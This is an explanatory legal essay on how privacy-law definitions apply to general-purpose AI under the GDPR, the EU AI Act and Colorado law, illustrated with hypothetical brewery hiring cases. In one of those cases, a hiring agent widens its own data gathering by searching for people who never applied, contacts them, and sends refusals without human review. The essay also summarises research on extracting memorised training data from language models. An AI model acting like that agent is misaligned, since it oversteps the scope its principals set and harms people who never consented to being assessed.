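# When definitions borrowed from privacy law fail for general-purpose AI systems

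## What do the privacy-law terms mean, and what makes an AI system general-purpose?

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. In Europe its main text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018. Its working vocabulary is small: personal data, processing, controller, processor, purpose limitation, automated decision. Much of it is older than the regulation. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), the meaning of "controller" and "processor" has not changed since a directive of 1995. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.)

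Legislators and regulators now apply privacy-law terms, or terms modelled on them, to general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, can draft a letter, translate a contract or rank job applicants. Often one company trains it, another builds it into a product and a third uses the product on people. In such an arrangement, the old terms may cover nobody, everyone who handled the model, or a company that had no say in what happened. The terms do work in some cases, and how often they fail is disputed.

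### A payroll in which every term fits

The European Commission's guide for businesses, *Application of the GDPR*, gives the example of a brewery that hires a payroll company to pay its staff. The brewery tells the company when to pay the wages, who has left and who has had a pay rise. The payroll company supplies the IT system and stores the employees' data. Each of the regulation's main terms clearly applies to some part of this example.

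The names, salaries and bank details are personal data, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (reprinted in *CHAPTER I*, from Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD). A staff number with no name beside it is still personal data if somebody can link it back to the employee by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the technology available. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a handbook chapter, illustrates this with the *Breyer* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing IP address was personal data in the hands of a website operator. The operator could not name the visitor, but German law gave it a way to get the name through the internet provider, for instance after a cyberattack. Data that nobody can reasonably trace back to a person are anonymous and fall outside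 the GDPR. Because the test depends on current technology, a dataset can stop being anonymous even if nobody changes it.

Processing is almost anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting and erasing it. The European Commission gives payroll administration and shredding documents as examples.

The brewery is the controller because it decides why and how the data is processed. The payroll company is the processor because it handles the data on the brewery's behalf. A controller need not decide every detail, but the EDPB says it must decide the purpose and the "essential means": which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. The payroll company may choose its own software and much of its own security without changing its role. The roles depend on who in fact decides, so calling a company a "processor" in a contract does not make it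 one. If the payroll company began using the salary data to sell loans, it would become a controller for that use and would also be breaking the law. The distinction matters because the controller carries most of the duties. It must comply with the regulation's principles and be able to prove that it does. The processor has fewer duties of its own but can also face fines.

Even this example involves a third party, the bank that receives the payment order from the payroll company. The bank decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep them, and the EDPB treats it as a separate controller. The operations can still be clearly separated, and one party is responsible for each.

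Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, stresses that the purpose determines what the organisation must tell people, which data it may hold and when it must delete them. The purpose of the brewery's payroll is to pay wages, so the brewery may record an employee's account number but has no reason to record a hobby.

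The last term, automated decision-making, comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for certain contracts, for laws that authorise the decision and for explicit consent. The payroll software decides very little, since a manager grants a rise and the software works out the new net pay. If the brewery instead let the software cancel the bonus of anyone who clocked in late three times, with no human review, Article 22 would very probably apply, and it would be clear on which day and at which step the decision was made.

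### From a model to a product

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. A general-purpose system is a usable product, built on such a model, that can itself serve many purposes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines both terms (European Commission, *Article 3*). Its definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and competence across a wide range of distinct tasks. The wording is the same in the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, so that year's amendments did not change it.

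Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission offers a rule of thumb in its answers to questions about the Act. Under this rule, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

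A model becomes a usable system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The system may be much narrower than the model inside it. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system, while a tool that only sorts CVs is a single-purpose system, even if its model could also write poetry. This distinction matters for the legal terms because a narrow product can have a clear purpose even if the model it uses does not.

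A model developer trains the model, an integrator builds its own product on someone else's model, and a deploying organisation, such as an employer or a bank, uses the product on people. Within the deploying organisation, an individual user types the request or reads the result. One company can have several of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chat assistant. The AI Act calls the developer the "provider" of the model, the integrator the "provider" of the system, and the deploying organisation the "deployer". An employer that only gives its staff licences for an existing model does not become that model's provider, according to the European Commission, whereas a firm that integrates the model into its own system may take on duties for the system.

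The developer knows how it trained the model but not that a brewery is hiring, while the brewery knows about the vacancy and the applicants but very little about the model. The applicants, whose data are involved, have no contract with anyone in this chain.

### What the payroll takes for granted

The privacy-law definitions are easy to apply to the payroll example because it meets four unstated assumptions: the purpose is known in advance, one party is in charge, there is a distinct act of deciding, and the records can be found. A general-purpose model may fail to meet any of them, though rarely all four at once.

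A developer cannot list every way customers will use its model, and the CNIL concedes that a sufficiently specific purpose may be hard to define during development. It accepts a description of the type of system and the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. This is workable, but it describes what the model can do rather than a planned use such as running the payroll.

Identifying the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is processed, was difficult even before AI. The EDPB gives the example of a company that stores customer data with a large cloud provider on "take it or leave it" terms. The company is still the controller, since it chose that service for its own purposes. This reasoning is sound for storage, because the service returns the data unchanged. It also seems sound for spreadsheets, which are general-purpose tools and have caused data protection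 law little trouble. But a manager who ranks applicants in a spreadsheet has to write the formula. With a language model, the manager may supply only the question, and the standard for comparing CVs comes largely from how the developer trained the model. The developer has then determined part of how the applicants are ranked, without knowing that the ranking took place.

Model output can also make it hard to say when a decision was made. If a job applicant is rejected, for example, the model may have produced a ranking, a summary or a draft email, which a person then followed closely, loosely or without reading it.

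The payroll company can look up an employee's record, correct it, and delete or return it when the contract ends. A trained model has no separate record for each person. Training on text adjusts a very large set of numbers, and people disagree about whether the resulting model contains personal data, partly because some attacks can extract details of the training data, as *AI Meets the GDPR* describes. This difficulty is mostly limited to training data, because a CV that someone pastes into a chat assistant is usually stored in an ordinary, searchable chat history.

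### Three ways to fill a vacancy

The same brewery advertises for a warehouse supervisor and receives 60 applications. The CVs contain names, addresses and work histories, and a few mention a trade union post or a year lost to illness. The three examples below of how the brewery handles the applications are hypothetical. Their contract terms are also assumed, and real terms vary.

In the pasted-CVs case, the brewery already pays for a general chat assistant, which staff use for emails and meeting notes. Its only contract for the assistant is with the model developer, which sells it directly on standard terms. Those terms make the developer the brewery's processor and bar it from training its models on what staff type. The brewery also accepts the developer's acceptable use policy, which forbids using the assistant to assess job applicants. The software doesn't enforce the ban, and the developer's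 website lists human resources among the things the assistant is good for. This combination is plausible, since DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, observes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly refer to HR and recruitment in their marketing.

The warehouse manager pastes the 60 CVs and the job advert into the assistant and asks for a ranking with reasons. The assistant returns a ranked list with a sentence on each applicant. The manager invites the top six, glances at a few others and has the office send everyone else a standard refusal. HR never learns how the shortlist was made, and the only record of the ranking is in the manager's chat history. The manager was still acting for the brewery, and the EDPB presumes that such processing by employees happens under the organisation's control. In a variant of the case, the manager uses a free personal account, so the brewery has no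 contract with the developer, and the developer may keep the text for training.

An integrator pays the model developer for access to its model and builds a CV filter on it, and the brewery subscribes to the filter. The brewery's only contract is with the integrator. It names the brewery as controller, the integrator as processor and the developer as a further processor under the integrator. It also allows the integrator to keep scores and hiring outcomes to improve its product. HR types in the job requirements, and applicants upload their CVs through the brewery's careers page. The filter adds the integrator's fixed instructions, which the brewery never sees, and sends everything to the model. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation for each applicant. Applicants who score 60 or more go into one folder, which a recruiter reads, and the rest go into a second, which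 the recruiter seldom opens. The integrator set the threshold, and the brewery could change it but has not.

Products like this are on sale. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Talenteria advertises that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, among other tasks, though it is unclear whether it also runs a model of its own. The testers sent the same CV, under ten candidate names, to ten identical job listings. The scores differed on both platforms, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. A generic CV that ChatGPT had written from the job description scored higher than the human-written one, although it named no employer or university. The test was small, covering two platforms and two kinds of job, but it is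 a reason not to treat such a score as a fixed fact about the applicant, the way a salary is a fixed fact about an employee.

The hiring agent does the recruiting itself. "AI agent" has no legal definition; the European Commission uses it for software that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for instance by calling other programs. The brewery subscribes to an agent that an integrator runs on a developer's model, and connects it to the company mailbox, calendar and applicant files. Again, the brewery has no contract with the developer. The HR director gives the agent one instruction, to find a warehouse supervisor who can start in March. The agent posts the advert and reads the 60 applications. It also searches a professional networking site for people who never applied, looks up information about the promising ones and writes to several of them. It books four interviews,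 one with a person from the networking site, and sends refusals to the other 57 applicants. The director meets the four and hires one.

The input data were therefore never a fixed set. They began as 60 CVs and grew with each search, drawing on outside services whose terms nobody at the brewery had read. The software produced messages and calendar entries, along with a log of its steps in which no single entry reads "reject". The EDPB reserves to the controller the choice of which data to use and about whom, but in this case that choice took shape while the software ran, and neither the director nor the integrator had made it beforehand.

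## Which definitions in AI statutes come from privacy law, and which do not?

Legislators can define a term as whatever an existing law means by it, copy a phrase from that law, or choose a word that only resembles an older one. If the new law refers to the old definition, a court ruling on that definition normally changes the new law as well. If it copies the wording, judges have a reason to follow the older case law but are not bound by it. If the word is only similar, judges have very little reason to follow those cases, though the resemblance can still lead a company to assign its duties to the wrong party.

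### The automated-decision rule, 1978 to 2026

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule to a French scandal over SAFARI, a planned government database that would have linked the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. The government's 1976 bill barred courts and public authorities from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private bodies and made it stricter for courts, which could not base such judgments on automated processing even in part. In both cases the ban covered only processing that defined the person's "profile or personality". The 1978 law, in the text printed by the French Sénat, opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen.

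Earlier German data protection laws had no such rule. French legislators were thinking about the future, and partly about American "crime coefficients". They feared that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility.

The rule was always unusual in data protection law. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, points out that it governs a type of decision, whereas most data protection rules govern the handling of data, and that it resembles administrative law on government decision-making. Bygrave thought the distinction made little practical difference because decisions inevitably involve data, but it may matter more for general-purpose models. A rule about decisions can apply without anyone settling whether a model contains personal data, though someone still has to identify the decision it applies to.

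The European Commission's first draft of an EU directive, in 1990, was nearly a translation of the French text. It covered "an administrative or private decision involving an assessment of his conduct" based solely on automatic processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The draft dropped the rule for courts and turned the ban into a right that member states were to grant. The European Parliament then proposed exceptions and a right to challenge the information used. In 1992 the Commission limited the rule to decisions "adversely affecting" the person.

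Article 15 of the final 1995 directive introduced the phrase that later laws copied. It covered a decision that "produces legal effects concerning him or significantly affects him" and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work or creditworthiness.

Article 22 of the GDPR kept the earlier article's structure but made two small changes. It added "similarly" before "significantly", and it replaced the condition about evaluating personal aspects with a reference to automated processing "including profiling". Djeffal reports that some commentators still read the old condition into the new text, while others object that the wording is clear without it. If the condition is gone, the rule covers the payroll software that cancels a bonus after three late arrivals, whether or not a count of late arrivals amounts to a profile. During the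 negotiations, the Parliament also wanted to restrict profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text left out "predominantly". A later chapter, *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, compares the two articles and concludes that Article 22 is stronger on its face, but raises doubts about it.

The phrase then spread from Europe to US state law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-190* (2021), known as the Colorado Privacy Act, lets consumers opt out of profiling "in furtherance of" decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". Many other state privacy laws have similar provisions, according to *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, submitted to Colorado's attorney general.

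The Colorado act borrows European wording, but its rule is not quite the same. European courts and regulators have to work out what "similarly significant" means, whereas the Colorado legislature listed the decisions it meant, including those on lending, housing, insurance and employment opportunities. The statute omits "solely", though the attorney general's rules partly restored it by denying the opt-out where a human meaningfully considers the data or the output and can change the result. The Colorado act also gives the consumer a choice where the French law imposed a prohibition.

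The Colorado Privacy Act lets consumers opt out of profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Its list of those decisions includes employment opportunities, but job applicants can't opt out because its definition of "consumer" excludes anyone acting "as a job applicant". The act's definition of profiling is very similar to the GDPR's but omits performance at work.

The phrase moved from privacy law into AI law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's first AI act. The act defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets a job, a loan, housing or another listed service. "Consumer" now meant any Colorado resident, including job applicants. The act applied to "artificial intelligence systems", defined by how they infer outputs from inputs,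 whether or not they processed personal data. That definition closely matches the one in the EU AI Act and does not come from privacy law.

The act also required the deploying organisation to tell people, "if applicable", about their opt-out right under the Privacy Act. That right would not have applied to the brewery's 60 applicants, because they are not consumers under the Privacy Act.

Two years later the Colorado General Assembly replaced the whole text with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The bill keeps the label "consequential decision" but drops "legal or similarly significant". Under the new definition, a decision counts if it "relates to" access to, selection for or pay in a listed field. The only part of the French sentence that remains after 48 years is the idea of a decision about a person.

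### What the 2026 act takes from the Colorado Privacy Act

The 2026 act replaced that phrase with a direct link to privacy law. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which by definition "processes personal data", and it gives "personal data" the same meaning as in the Privacy Act. The act is therefore tied more closely to privacy law than its predecessor was, though it copies less of the wording.

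By importing the Privacy Act's definition of personal data, the 2026 act also adopts its exceptions for de-identified data and publicly available information. The second exception covers whatever a controller reasonably believes the person has lawfully made public. It also brings in the term "controller", a role the 2026 act does not otherwise use. A recruiting tool that read only public online profiles might therefore process no "personal data" and fall outside the 2026 act. A court could still find that the tool's score for each person is itself personal data, since the person never published it. The problem is less acute for the brewery's hiring agent, because it also reads the applicants' CVs.

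To define "consumer", the legislature referred to the first part of the Privacy Act's definition, left out the part that excludes job applicants, and expressly added employees and applicants. It also had to disable several Privacy Act exceptions, including one for employment records, so that a rejected applicant could ask for a correction. *Colorado Privacy Act*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's online copy of the codified text, shows that the exclusion remains in the Privacy Act itself.

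The two acts now cover overlapping but different sets of businesses. The Privacy Act covers only controllers that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or at least 25,000 if they also profit from selling data. A brewery is unlikely to meet either threshold. The 2026 act's definition of a deployer has no such threshold.

The rights also differ in timing, according to FPF. Under the Privacy Act, a controller must explain the logic of its profiling beforehand, and the consumer may opt out unless a human is meaningfully involved. Under the 2026 act, a deploying organisation need only announce beforehand that it uses such a tool. The fuller explanation, data correction and human review come after a decision against the person. The acts also differ on how much the output must matter to a decision, with the Privacy Act using "in furtherance of" and the 2026 act using "materially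 influence".

As FPF argues, the 2026 act's list of covered decisions is narrower on employment than the Privacy Act's. It includes only opportunities that create or may create an employer-employee relationship, while the Privacy Act's list includes employment opportunities generally. For applicants, however, the 2026 act is broader, because the Privacy Act gives them no rights.

### The EU AI Act's two vocabularies

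The EU AI Act of 2024 borrows from the GDPR more openly than Colorado's laws do. Article 3 defines "personal data" and "profiling" by reference to Article 4 of the GDPR. Providers of systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes recruitment tools, can sometimes claim an exemption for minor tasks, but not if the system profiles people in the GDPR's sense.

Other passages copy the GDPR without citing it. The AI Act's definition of "biometric data" repeats the GDPR's but omits the requirement that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification, so it covers more data. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that produce "legal effects" or "similarly significantly" affect them. This wording comes from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, as revised by the GDPR. Article 86 drops the requirement that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing,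 so it is enough that the deploying organisation based its decision on the system's output.

The AI Act's main roles come from product law rather than privacy law. Product law governs the sale of goods such as toys, machines and medical devices. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the Act as a hybrid of product-safety regulation and rules that protect fundamental rights. EU product laws place most duties on the manufacturer. A 2008 decision on standard definitions describes a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The AI Act defines a "provider" in nearly the same way, as someone who develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark.

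The AI Act's term "intended purpose" comes from the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, where it means the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions or in sales material. The AI Act's definition refers to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Despite the shared word, the term has little in common with purpose limitation in privacy law, which holds a controller to its stated reason for collecting data. Under the AI Act, the provider's statement of what a system is for helps determine which requirements the system must meet. An employer that reused old CVs for marketing would raise a question of purpose limitation even if no AI were involved. If it ranked applicants with a tool meant for sorting invoices, it would depart from the tool's intended purpose, even if it had collected every CV for that vacancy.

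The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act used "user" for a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The European Parliament changed the term to "deployer" in its 2023 amendments, and the final Act uses that word with almost the same definition. "User" was a poor name because it could suggest the employee operating the system or the applicant being assessed, rather than the organisation responsible for using it.

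These definitions are from the 2024 version of the Act, which the AI Omnibus amended in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and clarifications of scope.

### Are developer and deployer just processor and controller?

The developer and deployer in Colorado's AI act resemble the processor and controller in its Privacy Act. In each pair, a supplier serves a customer, and the customer deals with the person affected. Some of the rules are also similar. A processor must provide the information needed for the controller's data protection assessments, and a developer must give the deployer documentation. Both acts divide liability according to fault and limit how far the parties can shift it by contract.

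The laws assign these roles on different grounds, however. A company becomes a controller or processor through what it does with personal data, but it becomes a provider under the AI Act by putting a system on the market. In Colorado, it becomes a developer mainly by selling or licensing a tool for covered decisions, making a component meant for such a tool, or altering another tool so that it becomes one.

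Suppose the integrator sold its CV filter as software that the brewery ran on its own server. The integrator would never see a CV, so it would be neither controller nor processor for the applicants' data, but it would still be the provider in the EU and the developer in Colorado. The payroll company, by contrast, is a processor even if it does everything by hand.

Privacy law and the EU AI Act also differ in who instructs whom. Under the Colorado Privacy Act, a processor must follow the controller's instructions and becomes a controller if it does not; European law is similar. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer must use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. In the screening-product case, the brewery therefore tells the integrator what to do with the CVs, while the integrator tells the brewery how to use the filter. The two sets of instructions are usually compatible,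 but if the brewery's HR department asked for the filter to rank people in a way the integrator's manual warned against, the brewery could be within its powers as controller and in breach of its duties as deployer.

In privacy law, a processor that departs from the controller's instructions takes on more responsibility. Under the liability rules that the Colorado General Assembly adopted in 2026, a developer is not liable for discrimination that results from a deployer using the tool in a way the developer neither intended, marketed nor contracted for. This rule is closer to a manufacturer's defence against a customer's misuse than to anything in privacy law.

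"Deployer" matches "controller" more closely than "developer" matches "processor". The brewery is both controller and deployer in all three hiring cases, and FPF expects many organisations to hold both roles. But a recruitment agency that ran the filter for the brewery, strictly on its orders, would probably be a deployer of the system and only a processor of the data. "Developer" does not correspond to "processor", though one firm may happen to be both if it also hosts the data. FPF notes that the 2026 act requires developers to disclose information about their tools, while the Privacy Act does not.

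The table sets out where each term comes from.

| Term | Source | Borrowing text | How borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, profiling | GDPR, Article 4 | EU AI Act, Article 3 | By reference |
| Biometric data | GDPR, Article 4 | EU AI Act, Article 3 | By wording, without the unique-identification condition |
| Legal or similarly significant effects | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Article 86 | By wording, without "solely" |
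| Legal or similarly significant effects | GDPR, Article 22 | Colorado Privacy Act (2021) | By wording, with a closed list of decisions |
| Consequential decision | Colorado Privacy Act | Colorado's 2024 AI act | By wording, with "material" added |
| Consequential decision | Colorado's 2024 AI act | Colorado's 2026 act | Label kept; only a resemblance to privacy law remains |
| Personal data | Colorado Privacy Act | Colorado's 2026 act | By reference |
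| Consumer | Colorado Privacy Act | Colorado's 2026 act | By reference to half the definition, with applicants and employees added |
| Provider | "Manufacturer" in EU product law | EU AI Act, Article 3 | By wording; not from privacy law |
| Intended purpose | Medical Device Regulation | EU AI Act, Article 3 | By wording; only resembles purpose limitation |
| Deployer | "User" in the 2021 proposal | EU AI Act, Article 3 | By wording; only resembles "controller" |
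| Developer, deployer | No privacy-law source | Colorado's 2024 and 2026 acts | Only resemble "processor" and "controller" |

### What the transplant debate predicts

A legal transplant is comparative lawyers' term for a rule or concept that moves from one legal system to another, and they disagree about what happens to it after the move. Most of that debate concerns moves between countries. The terms in the table have also moved between fields, from laws about records to laws about models, so theories of legal transplants apply to them only by analogy.

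Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that law changes mainly by borrowing, and that rules move easily between legal systems because they depend little on the society around them. On this view, legislators will keep using "personal data" in AI statutes because the definition is available and respected, and courts will cope with it. A poor fit may also last a long time, since borrowers take what is available and seldom check whether it suits them.

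Pierre Legrand argued in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that only the words of a rule can move from one legal culture to another, because the rule's meaning depends on the culture in which it is interpreted. If the same is true between fields of law, "personal data" in a model's parameters would be a new concept, and decades of rulings about files and databases would be a poor guide to it.

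Gunther Teubner's *Legal Irritants* (1998) examines good faith, a principle of continental contract law that an EU directive had brought into British law. Teubner expected the principle to act as an irritant, changing the law around it and acquiring a new meaning itself, rather than being absorbed or rejected. If the same holds for AI, regulators who apply privacy terms to models will also revise what those terms mean for ordinary records.

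The history of the automated-decision rule supports Watson on how easily wording spreads. Wording from a French law reached Colorado 43 years later, through EU law, and is still recognisable. The history also partly supports Legrand, because the rule changed from a prohibition in France to an opt-out with a closed list in Colorado. Legrand's argument is much weaker for the AI Act's references to the GDPR, because the Court of Justice is the final interpreter of both texts.

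Teubner's prediction matters most for the cases ahead, though so far there are only early signs of it. The European Commission's data omnibus of November 2025 proposed adding an article to the GDPR on developing and operating AI. In Colorado, FPF has asked the attorney general to clarify when a tool under the 2026 act also counts as profiling under the Privacy Act, and any answer would affect how businesses read the older law. The effect could also extend to payroll records. If a regulator decided that a model holds no personal data because nobody can readily look up a person in it, the regulator would have to explain why an old payroll archive that is just as hard to search still holds personal data.

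## Does a trained model contain personal data?

Most duties in the GDPR, and in the AI statutes that borrow its definitions, apply only where there is personal data. If a trained model contains personal data, every organisation that stores a copy is processing that data, even if it never uses the model. The organisation needs a lawful ground for keeping the copy, and the people the data relates to can ask it for access, correction or erasure. If the model contains none, the GDPR still covers personal data in the training text, in users' inputs and in the model's outputs, but not the model itself.

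Whether a trained model contains personal data changes little for the brewery's 60 applicants, because their CVs and the resulting rankings, scores and refusals are personal data in all three hiring cases. It matters more to people the brewery has never heard of, such as someone whose name and home address were on a web page that the developer copied for training. But an applicant's details can also be in the training data. If the warehouse manager types in an applicant's name and asks the assistant for background with web search switched off, any accurate detail that was not in the CV must come from the model.

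### How training can preserve a fact about a person

First, software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the token that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over a huge quantity of text. Afterwards, the developer can delete the text and keep only the weights.

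Suppose a local news page reports that Anna Keller of 12 Mill Lane has won a gardening prize. Training on that sentence changes a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and training on the next page changes many of them again. The model has no database row for Keller that someone could find and erase. But if the sentence appears on hundreds of pages, the adjustments add up, and the model may complete the words "Anna Keller of" with her address. Researchers call this memorisation. The model may also produce a plausible but wrong address, and a reader cannot tell which it is from the output alone.

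*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) states that all large language models memorise some training data, though the share may be very small. Two experiments give an idea of how much outsiders can recover.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began producing other text, which the researchers compared with a very large collection of web pages. For about $200 in usage fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, word for word. About 17% of the outputs they sampled contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers or email addresses. The method worked on one model from 2023, and the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary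 users see such details. But it showed that a developer's efforts to stop a model from reciting its training text can fail in ways the developer did not foresee.

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download on 50 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave each model short passages from the books and computed the probability that it would continue them word for word. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that it could regenerate almost all of it from the opening words. A famous novel appears online far more often than a private person's address, so the result does not carry over directly to personal data. But it shows that memorisation varies widely between models and texts, which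 makes a single answer for all models hard to defend.

### Two regulators, two starting points

The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) gives the clearest "no" from a regulator. It argues that a model consists of word fragments and of weights that each affect millions of different sentences, and that none of these points to a particular person the way an IP address or a staff number does. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the paper as saying that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals".

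On this view, storing a model is not processing under the GDPR. According to the summary of the paper in Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position*, people can still exercise their rights over the inputs and outputs of a system built on the model. Keller could ask the operator of a chat assistant to deal with an answer that contained her address, but she could not ask anyone to remove her from the weights. The approach is easy to apply, and the brewery does not have to investigate how the developer trained the model.

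A model's lack of readable records is weak evidence that it contains no personal data. A compressed file contains no readable names either, yet it stores them, because a program can restore the text. Whether a model resembles such a file depends on how much of its training data someone can recover from it. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), noted in opening a public consultation on AI models that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that whether models "store" personal data is the wrong question.

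The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model yields personal data depends on how likely anyone is to enter the right prompt in a given application. The same model could yield no personal data in a CV filter that accepts only a job description and a CV, but yield it in a chat assistant that answers questions about named people.

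Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether trained models contain personal data, because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that the answer depends on the model. The EDPB considers that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce them, and that information can relate to a person even in a form only machines can read. A model trained on personal data may still be anonymous if its developer can show that nobody could realistically extract the data.

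### The EDPB's test, step by step

The regulator first asks what the developer built the model to do. Some models are built to provide data about people in their training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice or one that answers questions about named individuals from its training data. The EDPB holds that such models can never be anonymous. A general chat model is harder to classify because its developer did not build it for this purpose, but users do ask it about people and it often answers.

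For every other model, the regulator estimates how likely it is that somebody with access to the model itself could extract personal data about people in the training set, and how likely it is that answers to queries could reveal such data, whether or not the user was looking for it. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for any person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

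The test applies to "any person", so a model trained on billions of web pages fails it if an attacker can recover one private phone number with modest effort. This is true even if the average risk is close to zero, because the test protects the few people whose risk is much higher than average.

The regulator then considers who might try to obtain personal data from the model. Besides cost, time and available technology, the EDPB considers how unusual the training records are and what other information an attacker could obtain. If anyone can download the model, an unknown number of people could attack it with unknown methods, while far fewer could attack one that only a company's employees can reach. The developer must also consider people who might gain access without permission, for instance after a leak. Like a dataset, a model can stop being anonymous as attacks improve.

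Next comes the evidence. The EDPB lists things a regulator may examine:

- how the developer chose its sources and whether it filtered out personal data before training;
- whether it used privacy-preserving methods, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one person's data;
- whether the model's design makes it less likely to output training data;
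- what audits the developer carried out, and which attacks it tested the model against;
- the documentation of all of this, including the results of the tests.

No item on the list is decisive. A filter that blocks addresses in a chat window lowers the likelihood of obtaining them through queries, but it may do nothing to stop someone who has the weights. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If the developer's documents do not convince the regulator, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

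In a comment on the news site Mondaq, a law firm calls the EDPB's test a high bar for developers. Most large models trained on the open web would probably fail it, given what extraction researchers have found, although the EDPB did not apply it to any actual model. Hamburg's objection also has some force. A test that depends on the ingenuity of attackers can give a different answer each year, and a company that builds a product on somebody else's model has little means of running it. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* makes a similar point about extraction-based approaches, which require a firm operating an AI system to put considerable effort into checking how the developer trained the model.

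### If the developer trained the model unlawfully

If the developer had no lawful ground for copying the news page about Keller, the EDPB leaves the consequences to the national regulators. Depending on the facts, a regulator can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself. It must keep the order proportionate, and may consider whether retraining would be enough. For later use of the model, the EDPB distinguishes three situations.

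If a developer unlawfully used personal data to train a model that still contains the data, its later use of the data may be unlawful too, but the regulator has to decide case by case. If the developer relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires it to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned, the original breach counts in that weighing. An order to delete the data would also prevent the developer from using it later.

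In the second scenario, another organisation deploys the model and is itself a controller for the personal data inside it. That organisation must appropriately check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. The EDPB mentions checking where the data came from, whether they originated in a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. The higher the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check must be. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law. A regulator may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

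This duty seems manageable for a company the size of the brewery if it means reading the developer's documentation and searching for rulings against the developer, but hopeless if it means inspecting the training data. The EDPB does not say how much checking between these two extremes it expects from a company with low-risk uses. Filters may count in the deploying organisation's favour if it cannot switch them off.

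In the third situation, the developer trained the model unlawfully but made it anonymous before anyone deployed it. The EDPB considers that the GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach does not affect that operation. If the brewery pastes CVs into such a model, the GDPR still applies to the CVs. Hamburg reaches nearly the same result for all large language models, because it regards them as free of personal data from the start. In practice, the two therefore disagree about proof, because the EDPB requires the developer to demonstrate that the model is anonymous and Hamburg presumes it.

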